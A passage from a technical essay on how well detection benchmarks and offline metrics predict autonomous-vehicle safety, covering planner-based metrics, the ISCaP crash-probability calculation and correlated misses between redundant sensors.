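Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tested how NDS responds to missed vehicles in real scenes. They started from the true boxes and deleted five vehicles per scene. NDS was roughly the same whether they deleted near vehicles or distant ones, and it hardly changed when they deleted fast vehicles instead of slow ones. They point out that false alarms have the same problem, since a phantom car directly ahead lowers mAP about as much as one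 30 m behind.

A simple remedy is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance. In the ten-car scene, a near car then counts five times as much as a distant one, so the detector that misses distant cars scores 0.93 and the one that misses near cars scores 0.67. Other researchers have built more elaborate scores around risk, such as the effort-based measures of Kaul and colleagues. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) used another risk-based score and found that PGD and BEVFusion, two detectors with strong conventional scores, looked weaker once safety-critical errors counted for more.

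A generic score could conceal that a detector finds distant cars but misses near ones, though real detectors seldom fail this way. In nuScenes, a car 3 m away can return 12,000 laser points, while one 80 m away returns at most about 100. A network that detects cars well from 100 points will usually detect them from 12,000.

### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, directly tested whether a detector's benchmark scores predict how well a car drives with it. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They installed each in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, a neural network called PlanT. The car then drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km each through dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source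 driving simulator.

For each detector, they recorded the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They also computed several offline scores from the logs. Two of these evaluate the planner's path instead of the detector's boxes. One is the average distance between that path and the path the planner would have chosen had it known the true objects, and the other is the distance between the two paths' end points.

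The table gives the Pearson correlations across the 16 detectors, without their signs. A value of 1 means the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS (with a 1 m matching limit) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
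| Average distance between paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | below 0.805 | 0.955 |

This is strong evidence that generic scores provide some information about driving. Plain average precision, which ignores distance, speed and context, closely tracked the number of collisions. Weighting it by distance predicted collisions better, as the critics would expect, but predicted the driving score less well. Schreier and colleagues suggest that the weighted score favours cautious cars that complete less of their route.

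The result is also convenient. Computing the offline scores took about four minutes per detector, and driving the routes took three days.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to matter. With only 16 detectors, a rough 95% interval around 0.907 runs from 0.75 to 0.97, so NDS's lead over average precision in predicting collisions (0.907 against 0.903) is not meaningful. Even the gap to 0.770 is uncertain, since the interval around 0.770 runs from 0.44 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals treat the detectors as independent when they are really eight pairs. But all the scores cover the same 16 detectors, which makes comparisons between scores somewhat more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest.

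The set-up also favoured a high correlation. Half of the detectors had received only half their training, which presumably widened the range of quality and made the detectors easier to tell apart. More importantly, the offline scores came from the same drives in which the collisions happened. A developer normally has to predict from one set of recordings how the car will behave elsewhere, which is harder.

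Schreier and colleagues warn that they used a single planner, and that another might react to different features of the detections. The simulator also gave the car its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly, so errors in perceiving either could not cause a crash. The study did not test whether the correlations hold for cameras, for another simulator or on real roads.

### Scoring the plan instead of the boxes

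Philion and colleagues extend the criticism of generic scores, arguing that if an error matters only because it changes what the car does, a metric should measure that change. Their metric, planning KL divergence (PKL), uses a neural planner that takes a map and two seconds of object boxes and predicts where the car will be at each moment over roughly the next four seconds. The planner divides the ground around the car into 30 cm squares and assigns each a probability.

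The metric runs the planner twice, once with the true objects o* and once with the detector's output A(s) for the sensor data s, and compares the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D(p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)))

Here x is the car's position, the sum runs over the future moments, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a simplified case with two outcomes, suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to the car stopping at a crossing when it is given the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian there and the probability drops to 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car that has no effect on the plan, the divergence is zero.

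PKL uses no hand-set weights, yet it rose more when Philion and colleagues deleted near or fast vehicles than when they deleted distant or slow ones. The moment with the worst PKL for Megvii, the leading detector of 2019, involved a false detection that made a truck ahead appear to move backwards, so the planner expected the car to stop. Philion and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked differently. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers' judgment of which was worse matched PKL's ranking.

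PKL also has the practical advantage of evaluating the detector at the confidence threshold the car would use. Average precision covers all thresholds, so it stays the same if a team picks a bad one. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) reports that Megvii's PKL, where lower is better, was 0.77 at a sensible threshold for cars and 2.61 at a threshold of 0.9.

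The evidence that PKL predicts safe driving is much weaker. No car was driven; the workers gave opinions about short animations, and some of their comments showed that they had misunderstood the task. The planner was fairly crude, since the square it rated most probable was correct only 19% of the time. PKL also misses any error that does not affect its planner's output. If the planner ignored pedestrians, PKL would not penalize a detector for missing all of them. Some errors change the plan only when it may be too late to react.

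Guo and colleagues applied PKL to all the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that Megvii's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37 at night, while its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. They suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. PKL therefore reflects both the detector's performance and the difficulty of the scene, and a team that looked only at PKL could conclude that its detector works better in the dark. They also used the median over all frames to limit the influence of outliers. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but not for a safety argument, where the outliers are the most important frames.

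Their study also found that rankings by PKL and by mAP had a rank correlation of 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. The two metrics mostly identify the same detectors as bad, but they often rank the good ones differently. A team close to deployment is choosing between good detectors, so its choice of metric can affect which one it picks.

The planner-based scores in the CARLA experiment did worse than average precision, but they were distances between paths, not PKL. A likely weakness of such a distance is that it is the same whether the car stops two metres too early or too late. The result therefore doesn't refute PKL, but anyone who wants to rely on planner-based metrics alone, which Philion and colleagues do not recommend, now has to show that they work. It is more sensible to use PKL as a check on average precision, and to look at the frames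 responsible when the two disagree about a detector.

### Comparing whole driving systems

Many newer systems use one large network to turn sensor data into a planned path, so a bounding-box score measures only part of what they do, and it doesn't apply if they produce no boxes. Researchers test these systems offline by comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took, or by checking the planned path for collisions and other faults. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks to test how well these offline scores predict driving performance in a simulator.

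NAVSIM, the offline benchmark, uses recordings of real traffic. The system plans a path for four seconds, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short routes in CARLA, on which other vehicles react to the car.

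Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Spearman's ρ, which compares only rankings. Across seven systems, distance from the human path barely predicted the driving score in CARLA. They report ρ = −0.36, which is not statistically significant, and the ranks in their table give −0.14. Across the eight systems with complete results on both benchmarks, the combined NAVSIM score predicted the CARLA score much better (ρ = 0.90). Of the four individual NAVSIM terms they report, progress was the best predictor (0.83) and collision avoidance the worst (0.45).

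Eight systems are too few to show that offline collision checks are nearly useless. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so their scores barely differ. Leaving out SafeDrive, which has the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score, raises the correlation between the two scores from 0.45 to about 0.67. Driving scores in CARLA also vary by around five points between runs of the same system, and most of the published scores come from single runs, so several systems could easily swap places in the ranking.

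The driving score also doesn't measure safety. It is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5. In the version used for the seven systems, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so two of them (0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low position to this penalty, but they also say that the version used for the eight systems reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so their explanation may be wrong. Even in that version, a car that stops halfway loses half its score, even if it endangers no one.

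The collision term is unnecessary for predicting this target, since Wang and colleagues obtained the same 0.90 by multiplying only the terms for drivable area and progress. Collision avoidance surely matters for safety, so this result probably has more to do with the driving score and the similarity of the eight systems. A useful follow-up would correlate the offline collision term with the number of collisions in the simulator, as Schreier and colleagues did for detectors.

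Two other studies also found that offline metrics can be poor predictors of closed-loop performance. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving model and found that offline collision measures were negatively correlated with closed-loop performance, while progress was positively correlated. The paper suggests that the offline test misjudges collisions because the other vehicles in it do not react. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker correlation between offline and closed-loop results in simulation than earlier studies had. A metric based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%.

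These results conflict less with the detector experiment than they seem to. Schreier and colleagues changed only one component and computed the scores on the same drives. Wang and colleagues compared systems with different networks, sensors and training data, and they compared scores from real recordings with scores from a simulator. An offline score is most trustworthy when a team replaces the detector in its own car and tests the new one on data from the roads where that car drives.

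### Where detectors stand in 2026

Scores on nuScenes have risen a great deal since 2019, when Megvii led with an mAP of 52.8% and an NDS of 63.3%. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a test-set mAP of 74.7% and NDS of 77.2% for a detector that combines cameras and lidar, slightly above the 74.5% and 76.7% it lists for MV2DFusion. Another camera and lidar detector, in *SARFusion* (2026), reached 72.5% and 74.4%. The official leaderboard may contain higher scores.

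MambaFusion's claimed lead is smaller than an inconsistency in its own figures. The five error values reported with its test result give an NDS of 76.3%, not the reported 77.2%, and 76.3% would place it behind MV2DFusion. The cause may be a harmless mistake in one of the error values, but the discrepancy shows that a half-point difference is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Results on the Waymo Open Dataset, another large benchmark, are not comparable with these. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark requires an overlap of 70% for vehicles and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, and that its main score takes heading into account. The harder of its two difficulty levels includes objects with a single laser point. On that level, a mid-sized version of the detector in *STELLAR* (2026) scored 66.8 when trained only on the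 benchmark's data and 75.7 after initial training on large amounts of other data.

The average in mAP includes traffic cones and construction vehicles, barely visible objects, and boxes that are 60 cm out of place, so an mAP of 75% does not mean that the detector overlooks a quarter of the cars in front of it. For the same reason, a detector with an mAP of 95% could still be unacceptable.

### A better model is not a failure rate

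The correlation of 0.907 is a reason to choose the detector with the higher score, but it doesn't show that either detector is safe enough. A correlation coefficient describes how consistently two quantities move together, and multiplying every collision rate by the same number leaves it unchanged. Suppose three detectors cause one, two and three collisions per 100 km in a simulator, and their average precision falls in equal steps from the first to the third. The correlation is perfect, and it would still be perfect if they caused one, two and three collisions per million km.

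A team could estimate a collision rate for a new detector by fitting a line through the 16 detectors, but the estimate would apply only to PlanT on those 36 CARLA routes. It would also be imprecise, because a correlation of 0.907 leaves about 18% of the variation in collisions unexplained. The bigger difficulty is that the routes total only about 54 km. A detector good enough to deploy should have no collisions over that distance, but one a thousand times worse might also have none, and the fitted line can't distinguish the two.

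Benchmark recordings are too short for this as well. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the nuScenes validation set, which contains about 122,000 objects in 6,019 labelled frames. These frames come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving, and the same parked car can appear in 40 frames and be counted 40 times. By comparison, the invented crossing budget in the previous section allowed perception one collision in 200 million encounters. The nuScenes team also picked the scenes by hand for being interesting, so even a perfect count of dangerous misses would not show how often they occur in ordinary traffic.

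Closed-loop comparisons have the same limit when collisions are rare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several perception pipelines in a simulator, with 465 runs each. The best had two collisions that braking could have prevented, and the others had between five and eight. If the best and worst pipelines were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as two against eight would occur about one time in nine. Unnecessary hard braking was more common, and the differences in it were statistically significant. *Check Your Blind Spots* concludes that the experiment characterises braking behaviour, not driving safety.

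Benchmark scores are still useful for discarding weak candidates and noticing when a new version of the network is worse, if the team also checks the results by class and distance. But they cannot justify a particular pass mark. For example, the stop-sign detector in the previous section had to reach an mAP of 0.90. A study showing that vehicles crash less when their detectors have higher mAP would not show that 0.90 is the right threshold.

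## Turning missed frames into a crash rate

Average precision gives no crash rate because it counts missed objects without asking how often the car depends on seeing them. Salay and colleagues calculate the rate from other measurements. Their method, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), is a template for the part of a safety case that connects a detector's test results to the vehicle's crashes. For each dangerous situation, it multiplies three quantities:

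crash probability = exposure × probability of a hazardous misperception × probability that this ends in a crash

The first quantity, exposure, is how often the car gets into the situation, such as waiting to turn left with another car approaching. The second is the chance that the detector then produces a sequence of errors that could make the car act dangerously, for example by missing the approaching car for long enough that the planner starts the turn. The third is the chance that such a sequence leads to a crash, since some will do no harm.

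### The terms of the sum

Detectors work better in some conditions than in others, so ISCaP splits the second quantity by condition. Written out in full, the upper limit on the crash probability is

P(crash) ≤ R + Σᵢ Eᵢ × Cᵢ × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × mᵢⱼ

where Eᵢ is the exposure to situation i, Cᵢ is the probability that a hazardous misperception there ends in a crash, sᵢⱼ is the share of such encounters that happen in condition j, and mᵢⱼ is the probability of a hazardous misperception in that condition. R covers everything the team did not think of. The conditions include rain, glare, and the colour and shape of the other vehicle.

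The terms can come from different people. The exposure comes from the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, and the shares can come from weather records or vehicle sales statistics. Engineers can estimate C by injecting errors into a simulator and counting crashes, or they can set it to 1, which is conservative. Only m depends on the detector, so the team only has to remeasure those rates after retraining a network.

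The terms are not always independent. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams. They point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections and long stopping distances tend to coincide. ISCaP can account for this if the team uses the share of slippery-road encounters that happen in rain, rather than the share of days in the year that are rainy.

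To estimate R, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing R on the remaining 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as people do, which is doubtful, since an automated car may brake hard because it detects a car that isn't there, and people rarely do this.

The measurements at the bottom of the calculation are what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware metrics. A risk-aware metric is the share of test frames, all from one situation and one condition, in which the detector makes one particular dangerous error. For a stopped car, the error is failing to detect the car directly ahead. A missed bicycle on the pavement doesn't count, nor does a phantom in the next lane. (As printed, the paper's formula counts the frames without the error, but its worked example uses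 the metric correctly as a miss rate.)

*MTBF Model for AVs* combines recorded motorway driving with perception data and calculates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors could lead to a failure of the vehicle, because the rest occur when no potentially dangerous traffic situation exists. The calculation assumes that a detector misses vehicles equally often at all speeds. According to the paper, this may not quite hold, because a fast car needs to see further ahead.

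### Fourteen frames out of fifty-five

Salay and colleagues work through the stopped-car situation. The approaching car uses the PointPillars detector and travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. To stop 4 m behind the other car at a comfortable deceleration of 2.01 m/s², it has to start braking about 35 m away. Stopping takes 5.5 s, during which the lidar delivers 55 frames.

If the perception system misses the stopped car and the planner interrupts the braking, the vehicle has to brake harder afterwards. Salay and colleagues used a physical model and simulations to find that the shortest interruption that causes a crash lasts 0.48 s and begins 19.65 m from the stopped car. They assume that the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can during the interruption.

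With 19.65 m left, comfortable braking has slowed the car to 7.9 m/s. After accelerating at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 s, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s and has 15.5 m left. It needs 15.4 m to stop at the example's maximum deceleration of 2.86 m/s², so any longer interruption would leave it too little room. That maximum is low for an emergency stop (Werling and colleagues use 7 m/s² in their own example), so a car with better brakes could tolerate a longer gap.

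An interruption of 0.48 s corresponds to five frames. Together with the nine misses it takes for the tracker to drop the car, that makes the minimum of 14. Salay and colleagues cautiously treat every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered and the tracker would have bridged them. They also assume that each frame is an independent trial with the same miss rate p. The probability of a hazardous misperception is then at most

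Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. To estimate p, they took frames with a car ahead from the KITTI dataset and separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, from the rest. They then replaced each measured miss rate with the upper end of its 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
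|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of encounters | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one crash in 10,000 encounters. The shares add up to more than 100% because both are upper bounds. Salay and colleagues assume a junction every 500 m, with a stopped car at each one. The moving car travels 1.11 m per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an encounter. Multiplying the crash probability per encounter by this rate gives their final result, a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame from this one situation.

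### From frames to kilometres

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper does not convert its result into a distance, but with an encounter every 500 m and one crash in 10,000 encounters, the bound allows a crash about every 5,000 km, or every 125 hours of driving.

The bound includes an allowance for sampling error, so it is not a prediction. If the measured miss rates of 5.2% and 4.5% were exactly right, the same formula would give 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per encounter, or about one crash every 850,000 km. This rate is lower than the bound by a factor of 170, and the allowance accounts for the whole difference. Its effect is so large because a hazardous sequence requires at least 14 misses, which makes its probability very sensitive to the miss rate. Raising the rate from 5.2% to 6.7% in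 ordinary scenes makes a hazardous sequence 19 times as likely, and raising it from 4.5% to 11.0% in crowded scenes makes one nearly 20,000 times as likely.

Salay and colleagues use a normal distribution to calculate the confidence interval for the miss rate in crowded scenes, which contribute most to the bound. They consider this adequate for more than 30 frames, but it is a poor approximation here because the 4.5% miss rate comes from only three misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 11.0% to 15.4%, the rate at which the probability of three or fewer misses in 67 frames falls to 0.5%.

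At a miss rate of 15.4%, the probability of 14 or more misses in a crowded scene rises to 3.7%, and the bound for all encounters rises to 1.6 × 10⁻³. The supported distance between crashes falls from 5,000 km to about 310 km. A one-sided limit would also be defensible, since the claim concerns only the highest plausible miss rate. That limit, 14.2%, gives about 590 km, still far below the published result.

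The remedy is cheap. Suppose the team tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones, 1,479, and still measured 4.5%. With so many frames the normal approximation is adequate, and the upper bound on the miss rate falls to 5.9%. The whole calculation then supports 44,000 km between crashes without any change to the detector. (The frames would have to come from different scenes, because ten frames of the same car say less about the detector than ten frames of different cars.)

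The best reason to use ISCaP is probably that it shows where more data would help most. The calculation is less convincing as evidence that the car is safe, and more frames of the same kind would not fix that.

### Cars that stay invisible

Missed frames clearly come in clusters, but the binomial formula treats the 55 frames of an approach as independent. If they were, a tracker with a miss rate of 6.7% would almost never lose a car, because nine consecutive misses would occur in about one encounter in 800 million. Kaul and colleagues found a 38-frame gap in a dataset far too small to contain such rare coincidences.

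Two of the assumptions in the stopped-car example therefore bias the estimated crash rate in opposite directions. Counting 14 scattered misses as a crash makes the estimate too high, while treating misses as independent makes it too low. These errors won't necessarily cancel out.

Salay and colleagues question whether misses are independent from frame to frame for unusual cars, because the cause of the misses may be different. Rain may disturb each frame separately, but a surface that reflects the laser badly will do so in every frame. They leave separate formulas for typical and unusual cars to future work.

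Even a very small number of unusual cars can dominate the result. If the detector misses a share u of stopped cars in every frame, the probability of a hazardous misperception becomes

u + (1 − u) × B(p)

where B(p) is the binomial result for the remaining cars. With u at one in 1,000, the car crashes at least once in 1,000 encounters, or about every 500 km. This remains true if the detector never misses a single frame of any other car, which would make it correct in 99.9% of frames. To support even the published 5,000 km, u would have to be below one in 10,000. For 850,000 km, it would have to be below about one in 1.7 million.

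The KITTI test could not have identified such cars. Even if each of the 1,479 ordinary frames showed a different vehicle, only one or two on average would be persistently invisible, and they would be indistinguishable from momentary lapses among the 77 misses.

Even intermittent misses can cause trouble. Suppose the detector misses each car in 2.8% of frames for 95% of cars, and in half of all frames for the other 5%. The average miss rate is again 5.2%, and misses are still independent from frame to frame for any given car. But the tracker now loses a car in about one encounter in 430, compared with about one in eight billion if all cars had the same 5.2% miss rate.

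A sounder approach is to count encounters instead of frames. Werling and colleagues give the example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, which is too rare to study in ordinary traffic. The team re-enacts this situation 1,000 times on a test track, varying the speed, the angle and the position of the vehicle in the proportions found in fleet data, and records whether each sensor detected the vehicle in time. A vehicle that a sensor never detects counts as one failed encounter, so the team doesn't have to assume anything about how its frames are related.

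This makes the result more trustworthy, but it supports a much weaker claim. A thousand encounters without a failure can support a failure rate of about one in 1,000, but nowhere near one in a million. Developers therefore try to combine several modest test results into a stronger claim, usually by adding sensors.

### Two sensors, one blind spot

If two sensors each miss one stopped car in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same car once in a million encounters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this argument to avoid having to record more than a billion hours of driving. It assumes the errors of different sensors are approximately independent because different physical effects cause them. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects that hardly affect a camera can confuse it. Heavy rain, fog and snow disturb both cameras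 and lidar, but the paper argues that a camera will tend to miss objects while a lidar may detect objects that aren't there.

Werling and colleagues give an illustrative calculation for a camera, a lidar and a radar, where the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. With so little data, a team should not conclude that the first sensor never fails. A common estimate adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. (A later example in the same document prints these values ten times too low.) If misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

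p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the redundant design reduces the testing by a factor of 100. But this reduction is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 includes something that defeats two sensors at once, such as a pedestrian behind a hedge. The true failure rate is then about ten times higher than calculated, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case.

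The same happens with two sensors. If 5% of each sensor's misses are shared, both fail together in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of encounters, or one in 20,000. That is fifty times as often as if their misses were independent. Halving each sensor's miss rate would cut independent double failures to a quarter, but shared ones only to half if the shared fraction stayed at 5%. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction. Werling and colleagues mention it but warn that such a parameter is hard to estimate from rare failures. When they can identify a common cause, they prefer to split the data by that cause and estimate the failure rates separately.

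Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly the errors of different neural networks are related. For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, they show that

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between the failures, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for identical ones. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and still 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Using different network designs made almost no difference. With a correlation of 0.58 and a failure rate of one in 1,000, the second network would prevent fewer than half of the first one's failures.

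Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the correlation to zero in some experiments, but it also made the individual networks worse. Showing them the same three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a crude imitation of different sensors, worked better, though still not well enough to justify the saving in test data. These were all toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so the values of ρ should not be applied to a car. The experiments do show that training two networks separately does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

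The team also can't easily prove independence by testing. Suppose it wants to show that both sensors fail together at most once in a million encounters. Testing the complete system directly requires about three million encounters without a failure, at 95% confidence. If independence were certain, fewer than 4,000 encounters per sensor would be enough. But according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is as low as one in 1,000 takes nearly four million encounters, more than the direct test requires. The team therefore has to argue for independence mainly from how the sensors work and how the engineers designed the system.

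That design has to keep the sensors separate in practice. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that many systems combine camera, radar and lidar into a single picture and need all three for that picture to be accurate. If mud covers the camera lens, such a system may fail even though a different design could have managed with radar and lidar alone. The paper recommends separate channels that can each support safe driving alone.

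Separate sensors can still share a weakness elsewhere in the system. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it. Calibration faults can misplace one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor appears healthy. A test that scores each sensor separately would not detect these failures.

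Voting cannot make up for shared misses either. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, consider systems that combine several detectors and accept an object if any one, a majority or all of them report it. Accepting any report reduces misses but lets through every detector's false alarms. Nagao and Machida show that, under any rule, reliability cannot exceed the share of cases in which at least one detector is right. For example, if two detectors both find the person in a picture, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, the best possible rule recovers two of the three objects.

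### How often a camera and a lidar miss the same object

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on real traffic scenes from the nuScenes validation set. For every labelled object, they recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it.

In Cao and colleagues' results, both detectors found 70.9% of objects within 10 m, only the camera found 10.4%, only the lidar found 13.5%, and neither found 5.2%. The camera therefore missed 18.7% and the lidar 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 0.187 × 0.156, or 2.9%, of the objects, rather than 5.2%. The first three percentage columns in the table are calculated from their results in the same way, and the last gives the shared misses they report.

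| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent. The difference is proportionally largest at close range, where it matters most. When the lidar detector missed an object within 10 m, the camera detector also missed it in a third of cases, compared with its usual miss rate of 18.7%. For cars at all distances, shared misses were almost twice as frequent as independence predicts (23.0% against 12.1%). Part of this effect comes from distance, since both detectors miss distant cars more often.

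The factor of 1.8 depends heavily on how often the sensors fail. Within 10 m, the correlation between their misses is about 0.16. If the same correlation held for two much better sensors that each missed one object in 1,000, they would fail together about 160 times as often as independence predicts. Nobody knows whether it would hold. Better sensors might share fewer weaknesses, or the few objects they still missed might be the ones that are difficult for any sensor.

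Like benchmark scores, the miss rates are a poor guide to how a deployed car would perform, because they include barely visible objects and boxes in slightly the wrong place. They also depend on the two detectors used, and stronger detectors would miss fewer objects. The data cover individual objects in individual frames, not whole approaches, and exclude false alarms. Cao and colleagues also had no measure of lighting or weather for each object, although both are obvious candidates for a common cause of misses.

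Their study is still useful for choosing sensors because it shows where a second one helps. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, probably because small objects return few laser points. Both detectors missed the same 46% of bicycles. The argument for relying on the camera to detect what the lidar misses is therefore stronger for cones than for bicycles. A team should make that argument separately for each class and distance, then test the hard cases again in complete encounters.

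### When there are no detections to count

ISCaP needs a detector whose misses can be counted. End-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking, may not have one. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such networks are replacing the traditional sequence of detector, tracker and planner. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes some end-to-end networks that skip detection entirely and others that learn it as an additional task.

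The second version is less of a problem for the method. As *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* explains, networks such as UniAD and SparseDrive still produce detections and tracks as intermediate outputs. A team can measure how often these detections miss a stopped car, but it can no longer assume that a miss keeps the vehicle from braking. The planner may use other information inside the network and brake anyway, or it may ignore a car that the network detected correctly. The team would have to test this connection, for example by removing the stopped car from the intermediate output and checking whether the plan changes.

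If the network has no such output, the risk-aware metrics and the count of 14 frames are lost. The rest of the sum remains. Stopped cars are just as common for an end-to-end network, and the laws of braking are the same. The team has to replace "the detector misses the car" with something it can observe from outside, such as "the car fails to brake by the last point at which it could still stop". It can then count how often this happens in each situation and condition:

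crash probability = exposure × probability of dangerous behaviour × probability that this ends in a crash

For a system with a supervising driver, the last term includes the chance that the driver does not intervene in time.

Counting behaviour helps because a car that the network never notices counts as one failure instead of 55. But each approach then provides only one result. To support the published bound of one crash in 10,000 encounters at the same confidence, a team would need about 53,000 approaches without a dangerous failure. Salay and colleagues supported it with 1,546 frames, but only by assuming independence.

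Existing tests of end-to-end systems are much smaller. *Safe2Drive* (2026) runs them in closed loop through 100 simulated scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 15 with a hidden pedestrian or other hidden vulnerable road user, and ten with a pedestrian who crosses where drivers do not expect it. It records collisions and other violations, which are the right things to count. But if a system passed all ten crossing scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in such encounters would still be about a quarter.

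*DriveSafer* (2026) reports a 48% reduction in catastrophic failures, which it defines as cases that score zero on the NAVSIM benchmark. This result is more relevant than a higher average score, but it compares models and does not give a failure rate on the road. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly judges that most public evidence in the field consists of benchmark results, and that practical systems will probably need separate mechanisms to monitor or limit the network.

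One such mechanism could be a conventional detector that triggers the brakes when the end-to-end network fails to react. Its misses can be counted, so ISCaP would apply to it directly. As with a camera and a lidar, the team would then need to know how often the detector misses the same cars that the network fails to react to. If both were trained on the same recordings, this could easily happen more often than by chance.

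## Building a test set that represents operation

To use ISCaP, a team needs a miss rate for each condition that affects the detector, and the share of encounters that happen in that condition. A test set can supply the miss rates if it contains enough separate examples of each condition. It seldom supplies the shares, because developers rarely collect images in the proportions a deployed machine would encounter. The shares have to come from weather records, traffic counts or fleet logs.

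### From the operational design domain to a sampling plan

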